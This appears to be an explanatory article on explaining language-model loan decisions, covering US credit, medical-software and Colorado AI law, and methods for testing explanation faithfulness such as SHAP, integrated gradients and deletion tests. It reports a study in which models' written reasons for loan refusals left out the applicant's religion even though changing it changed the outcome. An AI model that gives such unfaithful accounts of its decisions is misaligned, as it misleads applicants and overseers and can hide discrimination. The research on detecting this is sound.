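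A language model doesn't fit these methods well, because it has no separate score for each factor. It may not count as a credit scoring system under Regulation B, because the full legal definition requires a system to be based on statistical comparisons of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants. Every other system is classed as "judgmental", a category that includes decisions loan officers make from experience. A general-purpose language model instructed to assess letters probably falls into this category. But under the commentary, reasons from a judgmental system must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed, and when a language model is used, there may be no such person.

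### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In its press release for the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2022) explained that this included models so opaque that the lender could not accurately identify the reasons. Under the circular, a lender in that position could not comply, and the model's opacity did not excuse it.

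In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the checklist in the agency's sample forms unless it accurately states the reason for their decision.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The laws they interpreted, ECOA and Regulation B, still require specific and accurate reasons, and applicants can still sue under ECOA. The withdrawal removed an official statement that opacity is no defence, and lenders may reasonably expect less pressure from the CFPB, but they would be unwise to conclude that opacity is now a defence.

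### Does a bank have to understand its own model?

A lender might have to explain a model to a bank examiner even if it can't explain it to an applicant. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance that American banks had followed on "model risk", the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks test whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with what later happens, and let independent experts challenge it. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the regulators accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

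A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, on the grounds that it is new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers the lender's two-fact formula but not a language model that reads the same applicant's letter. The regulators still expect a bank to choose suitable controls for language models, but the guidance doesn't specify them.

Even where it applies, the guidance isn't binding, and the regulators expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law, including ECOA. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. None of this helps the applicant, but it leaves a bank examiner with less official text to rely on when asking how the language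 model works.

### A basis that a clinician can review

American law on medical software takes a different approach, which may suit language models better. Makers of software for diagnosis or treatment generally have to meet the medical device rules enforced by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2016, the law has exempted some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One of the four conditions for exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The other conditions exclude, among other things, software that analyses medical images.

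The FDA explains how it interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month. It recommends that the maker describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and on what data. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing information. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is. They are not legally binding, and makers can meet the condition in other ways.

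One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. It identifies the clinical guidelines it uses and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A doctor can open the guidelines and check the match herself. If a language model produced the list, she could check it in the same way without knowing how the model computed it. In this case, the basis of a recommendation is the evidence that supports it, so the condition calls for something closer to a justification than a causal explanation.

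The FDA does ask for more in places, including that clinicians be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A label such as "statistical modeling" or "AI/ML techniques" may summarize the general approach, but it hardly explains that. A maker might also struggle to show that what a model learned from web text comes from well-understood and accepted sources, which matters in some of the agency's examples. The exemption isn't available for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that clinicians won't have time to review the basis for the software's advice, and that people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine's advice uncritically.

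If software doesn't meet the condition, a hospital may still be able to use it, but it counts as a device and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. This provision doesn't give patients a right to an explanation. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in the US, but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that focuses on telling people about automated decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still stop it.

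The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation that used the system must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can ask which kinds of personal data were used, have factual errors corrected, and request a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The organisation may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person it is doing so. A lender's ECOA notice can satisfy both laws if it also contains what Colorado requires.

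Describing the system's role is fairly easy, but the state attorney general's draft rules require more. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that the August draft required specific principal reasons for the outcome. An organisation that could not accurately explain those reasons, or how the system had influenced the decision, would be in violation, so this may be the most demanding rule of all for language models.

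It may not survive in that form. The attorney general's office published a revised draft on October 6, with final rules to follow a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's submission for that hearing, argues that parts of the revised draft go beyond the statute and are unworkable, and asks for at least another year before the duties begin. The office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

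### What could the lender truthfully write?

Suppose the lender is American and followed the language model's advice to refuse the application. The simplest honest letter would be "Our AI system recommended that we refuse your application." This gives no specific reason, so it does not meet the legal requirement, and neither does "you did not reach our qualifying score".

The lender could tick "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", one of the reasons on the sample form. The applicant did miss two payments, but they may not be the reason for the decision. The lender could also copy the reasons that the model wrote, but in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, such reasons rarely mentioned religion even when changing the applicant's religion had changed the outcome. In those cases, a letter that gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason would have been inaccurate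 and hidden a possible violation of ECOA, which prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of religion.

To do better, the lender has to run tests. Say it gives the model the original letter 100 times and gets 90 refusals. It then deletes the sentence about the missed payments and gets 20. That looks convincing, except that the same sentence mentions the daughter's hospital stay. So the lender changes it to "My daughter was in hospital last spring" and gets 25 refusals, which suggests that the missed payments made most of the difference. Now it could write:

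"We used a language model to assess your application and followed its recommendation. The main reason for the refusal was your two missed payments. When we removed them from your letter, the model usually recommended approval."

With invented numbers this clear, the lender's letter is probably truthful enough for Regulation B, and it resembles the kind of explanation the EU's highest court suggested. But this assumes the lender has looked for other causes. If changing the name at the bottom of the applicant's letter had cut the refusals from 90 to 60, the name would have mattered too, and the lender would face possible discrimination, a much more serious problem than the wording of its own letter. If the applicant's original letter had produced only 55 refusals in 100 runs, the refusal would have been partly a matter of chance, a reason the sample form has no box for.

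The lender could avoid these problems by having an officer decide before she sees the model's output. Her reasons would then be the reasons for the refusal. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) reports that under one version of Colorado's draft rules, a record of her independent judgment could help show that the system had not materially influenced the decision. Or the lender could adopt and apply a rule against lending to anyone with two missed payments in the past year. In either case, the refusal letter would be easy to write because the language model would no longer be making the decision.

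## Why is a faithful explanation hard to give and hard to check?

The lender's letter to the refused applicant was based on several hundred runs of the model and on the assumption that nobody had overlooked another cause. More runs would make its explanation more reliable, but much of the difficulty of explaining a language model's predictions faithfully comes from how the model computes. That difficulty would remain even if the lender had every parameter and a large research budget.

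### Too many steps and no fixed weights

A model the size of Solar Open 2 uses 15 billion parameters for each token, with roughly one multiplication per parameter. Reading a 300-token letter therefore takes about 4.5 trillion multiplications. A person who checked one every second would need more than 140,000 years to check them all.

Size alone wouldn't rule out a good explanation. If the model only added up fixed contributions, a computer could total them for each phrase in the letter and print a short list, much like the lender's. The list breaks down because the effect of one phrase depends on the others. In this invented example, z is again the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve":

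| What the letter mentions | z |
|---|---|
| Neither missed payments nor a hospital stay | −2 |
| Only the hospital stay | −2 |
| Only the missed payments | +2 |
| Both | 0 |

How much a phrase counts depends on what else the letter says. In the letter that mentions both the missed payments and the hospital stay, deleting the hospital stay raises z from 0 to +2, so it counted 2 in the applicant's favour. In a letter without missed payments, the hospital stay makes no difference. The missed payments add 4 to z if the letter doesn't mention the hospital stay and 2 if it does. An explanation with one number per phrase has to use one of these values or average them, as Shapley values do. With 20 phrases, there are more than a million combinations to average over.

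Attention heads create such interactions in every layer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a head's output as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the head computes from the tokens' hidden states, and d is the width of Q. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for each pair of tokens, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses the weights to add up the rows of V. A head computes new weights for every letter, whereas the lender's weight of 0.9 is the same for every applicant. Replacing "in hospital" with "on holiday" changes the information that the head passes on, and may also change how much weight the head gives to the surrounding words.

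### Three features in two dimensions

A hidden state would be easier to explain if each number in it stood for one property of the text, such as a missed payment. Researchers call such a property a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They found that a network can represent more features than it has numbers to store them in by letting the features overlap, which they call superposition.

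Three features fit into two numbers if each one has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

```
  hospital stay
  (-0.5, 0.87)
          \
           \
            o---------- missed payments
           /            (1, 0)
          /
  (-0.5, -0.87)
  long employment
```

A letter that mentions only the missed payments has the hidden state (1, 0). To read a feature, the network multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for the missed payments and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The −0.5s are interference, caused by the overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* collects such values in an interference matrix, which here would have 1s on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The network then sets negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

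A letter that mentions both the missed payments and the hospital stay has the hidden state (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two directions. Each of these two features then has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If the letter mentions all three features, the directions cancel out and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as for a letter that mentions none of them.

The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features to represent with only two numbers. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Between these extremes, a network can let some features overlap and still lose others completely, according to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026).

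Larger networks have much more room for this, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers could in principle hold far more than 4,096 features, with each number contributing a little to many of them. That would fit what Elhage and colleagues observed, that single neurons in large language models seldom match one clear property. They caution that it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

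### Backup routes and long answers

A model runs many computations in parallel, and some may do the same job. Suppose two groups of attention heads both detect the missed payments, and either group is enough to produce a refusal. If we switch off either group alone, the model still refuses, so somebody testing one group at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal the backup, but the 3,121 components in a model of Solar Open 2's dimensions form about 4.9 million pairs. A model may also have more than one backup, which testing pairs would miss.

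A long answer adds another complication, because every token that the software draws becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole reply is a product:

p(reply) = p(t₁ | letter) × p(t₂ | letter, t₁) × p(t₃ | letter, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose the first token of the reply is "Unfortunately", which had a probability of only 55%, and the ninetieth is "refuse". The letter and the first 89 tokens of the reply both helped to produce "refuse". To test whether the missed payments mattered, we could delete them from the letter and keep those 89 tokens. "Refuse" might then stay almost certain, because the reply already reads like a refusal. We could instead delete the missed payments and let the model start its reply again, but it might then write an approval with no corresponding token to compare. Both experiments are reasonable, and they can give opposite answers.

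### Why training doesn't create parts we can name

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, blame the standard way of training for many of these problems. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be explainable, so the diagnosis suits them. But the argument is easy to check. Standard training adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity, the loss:

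loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nothing else enters the loss, so it does not reward a network for keeping missed payments and hospital stays separate, as long as the network's predictions are good.

Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which someone multiplies all the lists of numbers that represent words by a matrix M that can be undone, then builds the reverse step, M⁻¹, into the weights that follow. The predictions and the loss stay the same, but each number is now a mixture of the old ones. If the third number used to stand for missed payments, it no longer does. Because the loss is the same for both versions, training on the loss alone does not favor the old one.

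Training a network for prediction doesn't ensure that it will have parts people can name, but such parts do sometimes appear. Some steps in a network treat each number separately, which can encourage features to line up with single neurons. Researchers have found neurons in image models that respond to curves.

### Two models that fit the same data

A lender might have two records of an applicant's missed payments, its own (x₁) and a credit agency's (x₂). If the two records agreed for every past customer, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ would make identical predictions on all the lender's data. But their true explanations would differ, because each model ignores the record the other uses. If the agency's record for a new applicant contained a mistake, it would affect only the second model's prediction.

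Anyone who can run the model with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 can find out which record it uses. But the lender can't tell from the past data which of the two models it should have, and small details of training may determine which one it gets. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes it as several models being about equally accurate but working differently, and notes that their explanations of the same prediction may differ.

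Madsen and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives an example with AI agents that choose a series of actions. Formal checks confirmed that the agents behaved identically, yet the attributions for their decisions differed. When the researchers changed the environment, the agents began to behave differently too, so the differences in attributions weren't just noise.

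Explanations of two models can contradict each other and still both be faithful, each to its own model. The applicant might still feel that the reasons he was given were arbitrary, since another training run could have produced an equally accurate model and different reasons.

### One network with thousands of explanations

Several conflicting explanations for a single model would be more troubling. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one description of a network's mechanism can meet the usual standards. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

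The network was small enough to search exhaustively. In one approach, the researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all.

The other approach started from two candidate algorithms. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that might carry out an algorithm's intermediate steps, changed their values, and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

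As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either, because several were equally simple.

A network that computes XOR is far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. A language model does a vast number of tasks, so perhaps fewer explanations would fit it. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why, which seems fair.

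The ambiguity arises when we replace the network's full computation, which we can print, with something short enough to understand. How much it matters depends on the question. An applicant who only wants to know whether the model would have approved him without the missed payments can ignore it, because the model's response to a particular edited letter is a fact (apart from random sampling). But the ambiguity could lead an engineer who wants to remove the model's sensitivity to religion to repair the wrong part.

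### Checking without an answer key

As Agarwal and colleagues note, faithfulness is hard to evaluate because there is no true explanation to compare with. Researchers can only test whether an explanation has consequences that a true one would have.

One easy check is to run an explanation method on a network with random parameters, which hasn't learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several popular explanation methods can produce plausible results for such networks. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. If a method's results look as convincing on a random network as on the bank's model, the bank has learned little from them. A method that passes this check may still give unfaithful explanations.

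### Deleting words from the letter

The best-known tests delete text. Suppose the explanation is a phrase that supposedly led to the refusal. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(refuse | whole letter) − p(refuse | letter without the phrase)

sufficiency = p(refuse | whole letter) − p(refuse | phrase alone)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) explains that comprehensiveness captures whether the phrase an explanation highlights is necessary for the prediction, and sufficiency captures whether it is enough on its own. If an explanation scores every word, researchers can delete the top word, then the top two, and so on, and average the results. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) does this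 for up to five words in short texts, using log probabilities.

The two measures can disagree about which explanation is better. In this invented example, the whole letter has a 0.90 probability of refusal:

| Phrase offered as the explanation | Refusal without it | Refusal from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed two payments last spring" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
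| "would like to borrow 6,000 to replace my car" | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The missed payments score better on comprehensiveness, but the request for money scores better on sufficiency, probably because a model given only the request has no evidence that the applicant will repay.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity). In their view, a highlighted phrase has no definite meaning. It might mean that the refusal depended on the phrase, or that the phrase alone would have produced it, so they don't conclude that one measure is right and the others wrong. We have to decide which claim to test based on how the explanation will be used. For a refusal letter, one purpose they stress is helping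 applicants see where they fell short. Comprehensiveness therefore seems the better choice in the example, since telling the applicant that he was refused because he asked for money wouldn't help him.

Comprehensiveness can miss evidence that the letter repeats. If the applicant writes "I missed two payments" and later "I fell behind twice", deleting either phrase alone may not change the output, so each will look irrelevant. The backup problem therefore also occurs in the text.

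Deletion can also leave strange text. Without the word "missed", the letter begins "I two payments last spring". If the model's prediction changes, either the missing information or the broken sentence may be the cause.

Researchers have tried to avoid this by retraining. A procedure called ROAR removes the supposedly important features from the data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on incomplete inputs, so their strangeness matters less. But its accuracy doesn't necessarily show which features the old model used. If the old model was f = x₁ and we delete x₁, the new one can learn f = x₂ and be just as accurate if x₂ carries the same information. We would then wrongly conclude that x₁ hadn't mattered to the old model. ROAR is better at showing whether the deleted features contained information that the rest of the data lacks.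 Retraining a large language model for every explanation would also take far too much computation.

### Predicting what the model will do

A list of scores makes predictions about what happens when the input changes, and infidelity measures how wrong these predictions are. It is the average of

(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

over many changes I to the input x. Here s is the model's score, φ is the list, and φ · I is the fall in the score that the list predicts. For the lender's formula, the weights 0.9 and −0.2 predict every change in z exactly, so infidelity is zero. In the example of the hospital stay, we could give the missed payments +2 and the hospital stay −2. This list correctly predicts what happens if we delete either phrase. If we delete both, it predicts no change, but z falls by 2. Infidelity catches this error only if the changes we try include deleting both.

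Explanations in ordinary language don't give numbers, so researchers test them in other ways. One test is simulatability, in which a person or another model tries to predict the model's output with and without the explanation. If the predictions are right 80% of the time with it and 65% without it, the explanation scores 0.15. The score measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model, which is often what a loan officer needs, but it can't show that the explanation describes the mechanism. Someone who believes the model is f = x₁ when it is actually f = x₂ will predict its output perfectly until the two records disagree. An explanation may also raise the score by giving away the answer, for instance by mentioning that the model refused.

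Counterfactual tests change the input and check whether the explanation accounts for any change in the prediction. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed inserting a word into the text. If the prediction changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues used similar logic with religion. A failure is strong evidence that the explanation left something out, provided that the prediction didn't change because of random sampling. A pass is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the testers may not have tried the change that matters, and an explanation that mentions every word in the input would always pass.

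*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a graded version. It measures how much changing each concept in a question affects the model's answers, estimates how often the model's explanations imply that the concept had an effect, and compares the two. It is harder for a model to pass this test by mentioning every concept, because its explanations should rarely cite concepts with negligible effects.

Other tests alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same after the cuts or added mistakes, the model probably didn't need that text. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes between an answer that depends on the reasoning text and an explanation that reflects how the model decided. These tests mostly check whether the answer depends on the text. A model could need its reasoning text to reach an answer and still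 not mention religion in that text.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a known correct explanation by planting a rule, which means training a model to follow a rule they chose. For example, they could train it to refuse every letter that contains the word "spring" and see whether an explanation method finds that word. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) comes with 86 planted-rule cases, including rules with two alternative triggers, rules that need both triggers, and near misses. Such cases can expose a bad method, but a method's success on them is less conclusive, because a planted rule may be much simpler than anything a model learns by itself, and the model may not follow the rule in the way researchers intended.

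Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used the same idea to evaluate seven tests of faithfulness. They gave two versions of a language model different false facts, mostly by putting them in the prompt. For example, the first version might be given the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the second that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and guessing would get this right half the time.

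Zaman and Srivastava tried this with two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four kinds of question. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than chance. Rewording the chain of thought was the most reliable test. It scored above 50% in all eight comparisons, but the margin was statistically significant in only five.

The lowest scores were for inserting random words, at 0% throughout, and simulatability, which never reached 8%. Both tests give yes-or-no verdicts, so they often rate the two explanations equally, and the scoring counts a tie as a failure. The low scores show that these tests rarely separated the explanations, but they don't show that the tests rated the unfaithful ones higher. The edits meant to create false beliefs didn't always work either. By the researchers' own check, the edits for analogy questions worked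 less than half the time.

Some graded tests did well on one model and badly on the other, which ties can't explain. On the questions about simple facts, the test that replaces the chain of thought with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. On the analogy questions, a test that compares which input words mattered to the answer and to the explanation showed the reverse pattern, with about 32% for Qwen and 94% for Gemma when the model reasoned first. The four tests that the researchers tried on larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve. A bank therefore can't assume that a faithfulness test that worked on someone else's model will work on its own.

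### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues reduce faithfulness to two conditions. Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts how the output responds to a change, within a stated tolerance:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Validity means that training prepared the model for the changed inputs or internal values on which we test it. Otherwise, we may only learn how it reacts to something unfamiliar. The two conditions help to sort the failures so far:

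| Failure | Condition it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One number per phrase, although phrases interact | Agreement | The list is wrong when two phrases change together |
| A backup route makes a component look irrelevant | Agreement | Switching off both routes has an effect that the explanation doesn't predict |
| The stated reasons leave out religion | Agreement | Changing the religion changes the decision |
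| Deleting a word leaves a broken sentence | Possibly validity | The model may be reacting to the broken sentence |
| Two facts always occur together | Neither, on familiar inputs | Both explanations predict the same changes |

Madsen and colleagues use the conditions to criticise post-hoc methods in general. Gradients, for instance, measure the effect of tiny changes, so they may not match the effect of deleting a whole word. Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into candidate features, may find features that play no part in the prediction. These are good reasons to doubt that these methods guarantee a faithful explanation, but they may still produce one in a particular case.

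The conditions also leave open how large the tolerance should be and which changes to try. For example, the list with +2 and −2 agrees perfectly with the model if we delete one phrase at a time, but fails if we delete both. Validity is also a matter of degree for a language model, because its training text probably contained many broken sentences.

The last row of the table is the most awkward, because telling f = x₁ from f = x₂ requires an input on which the two records differ. Training never included one, so validity rules it out. Madsen and colleagues' definition of an inherently interpretable model would help, because it also requires that the facts named in an explanation be part of the computation. Anyone can check this for a two-variable formula by reading it, but for a language model, one would first have to find where, and in what form, it represents those facts.

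A bank that rents its model can test agreement by editing letters and comparing the results with the explanation. Validity is harder for the bank to judge because it depends on training data that the developer may not have published.

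## Can we score which words mattered?

The lender edited the applicant's letter and ran the model again to find out why it had refused him. Attribution methods do something similar for every word and give each one a score. Software often shows these scores by colouring the words that counted for or against the output. Each method defines its scores exactly, but they are easy to misread, even for a text of two words.

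### Deleting one word

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and measure how far the output falls. This is the comprehensiveness measure from the previous section. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, and we don't need access to the model's parameters.

Take two invented models that rate how positive a text is:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
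| No words | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | +2 |
| "bad" | −3 | 0 |
| "not bad" | +2 | +2 |

For model A, deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the output from +2 to −1, so "bad" scores +3. Deleting "not" lowers it from +2 to −3, so "not" scores +5. Each score correctly measures the effect of one deletion, but together they add up to 8, while the output is 2. Either deletion breaks up the phrase "not bad", so both scores include the phrase's full effect.

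### Averaging over every combination

Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to explain predictions under the name SHAP. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when the model sees only those words. This is the same as adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of word i. For "not bad" and model A there are two orders:

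| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +3 |
| "bad", then "not" | +5 | −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +2 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output minus the baseline output. An absent word must score zero. If a word contributes at least as much to one model as to another, whatever other words are present, its score for the first model must not be lower. In the imaginary lender's formula, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average customer has one missed payment and six years in the job, this gives the +0.9 and +0.4 from the first section.

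The score for "bad" is zero because an effect of +3 and an effect of −3 cancel out. The word still affects the output, since deleting it changes the output by 3. Model B also gets +2 for "not" and 0 for "bad", but it ignores "bad" completely. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which of the two models produced them.

A third number, for the pair of words, would fix this. Model A's output is the sum of −1 if "not" is present, −3 if "bad" is present, and +6 if both are. But a letter of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs of tokens, and interactions can also involve three or more tokens.

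Exact Shapley values also require far too much computation for long texts, because n tokens form 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 tokens. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for every model is very unlikely. In practice, software runs the model on a sample of combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP then fits a linear formula to the results, weighting them so that the fit gives Shapley values. An older method, LIME, also fits a linear formula to altered copies of the text but uses rule-of-thumb weights.

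One can also score groups of words. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of grouping 200 tokens into 8 features, which leaves 256 combinations. But somebody has to choose the groups, and if the missed payments and the hospital stay go into the same one, the scores can't show that the missed payments counted against the applicant and the hospital stay counted for him.

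### Following the gradient

We can slightly change the numbers that represent words instead of removing the words. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when we adjust one of those numbers by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens, which takes much less computation than deleting the words one at a time.

But the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of a large one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient score would give x no credit, even though f would be 0 if x were 0. A language model that is already almost certain to refuse could behave like this. Small changes to "missed" would barely affect the probability, but deleting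 the whole phrase might reverse the decision.

Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in f. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

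To apply this to "not bad", we need a version of model A that also accepts partly present words. Suppose its output is F(a, b) = −a − 3b + 6ab, where a and b run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of "not" and "bad" is present. Halfway along the path, at a = b = ½, the gradient is −1 + 3 = 2 for "not" and −3 + 3 = 0 for "bad". These are also the averages over the whole path, so the scores are again +2 and 0.

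Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always match. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

They needed 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. That is small compared with 2ⁿ, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters.

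In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied the random-parameter check from the previous section to image networks. Plain gradients passed, but a popular refinement called guided backpropagation kept highlighting much the same outlines even with random parameters. It had mostly been detecting edges in the image, so people could learn little about the network from it.

### What stands in for a missing word?

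All these methods compare the text with a version that has something removed, but there is no natural way to remove a word. Deleting even one can leave a broken sentence. Shapley values make this worse, because most of the word combinations they average over are fragments such as "I last hospital years car". Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that inputs so unlike the training data could distort the scores.

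Lundberg and Lee's own definition avoids fragments by setting v(S) to the model's average output over all inputs that share the features in S. For a letter, this means filling the gap in "I ___ two payments last spring" with likely words and averaging the results. "Missed" and "made" both fit, so the score would depend on how often people write each one. Nobody can compute this average exactly for free text, and the usual shortcut fills the gaps as if words were independent of each other, which produces nonsense again.

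Integrated gradients usually replace a token's list of numbers with zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that this isn't a valid input for a text network, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zeros come to represent unimportance. They tested this on networks from 2017, so a bank would have to check whether it holds for its own model. Another remedy is to mask words during training, as Madsen and colleagues do, so that inputs with gaps resemble those the model was trained on.

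### Correct scores that contradict each other

For model A, the word "bad" can have a negative, a positive or a zero score:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model each word alone | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Delete each word from "not bad" | +5 | +3 | +8 |
| Shapley values | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Every row is correct, and each answers a different question about the same model.

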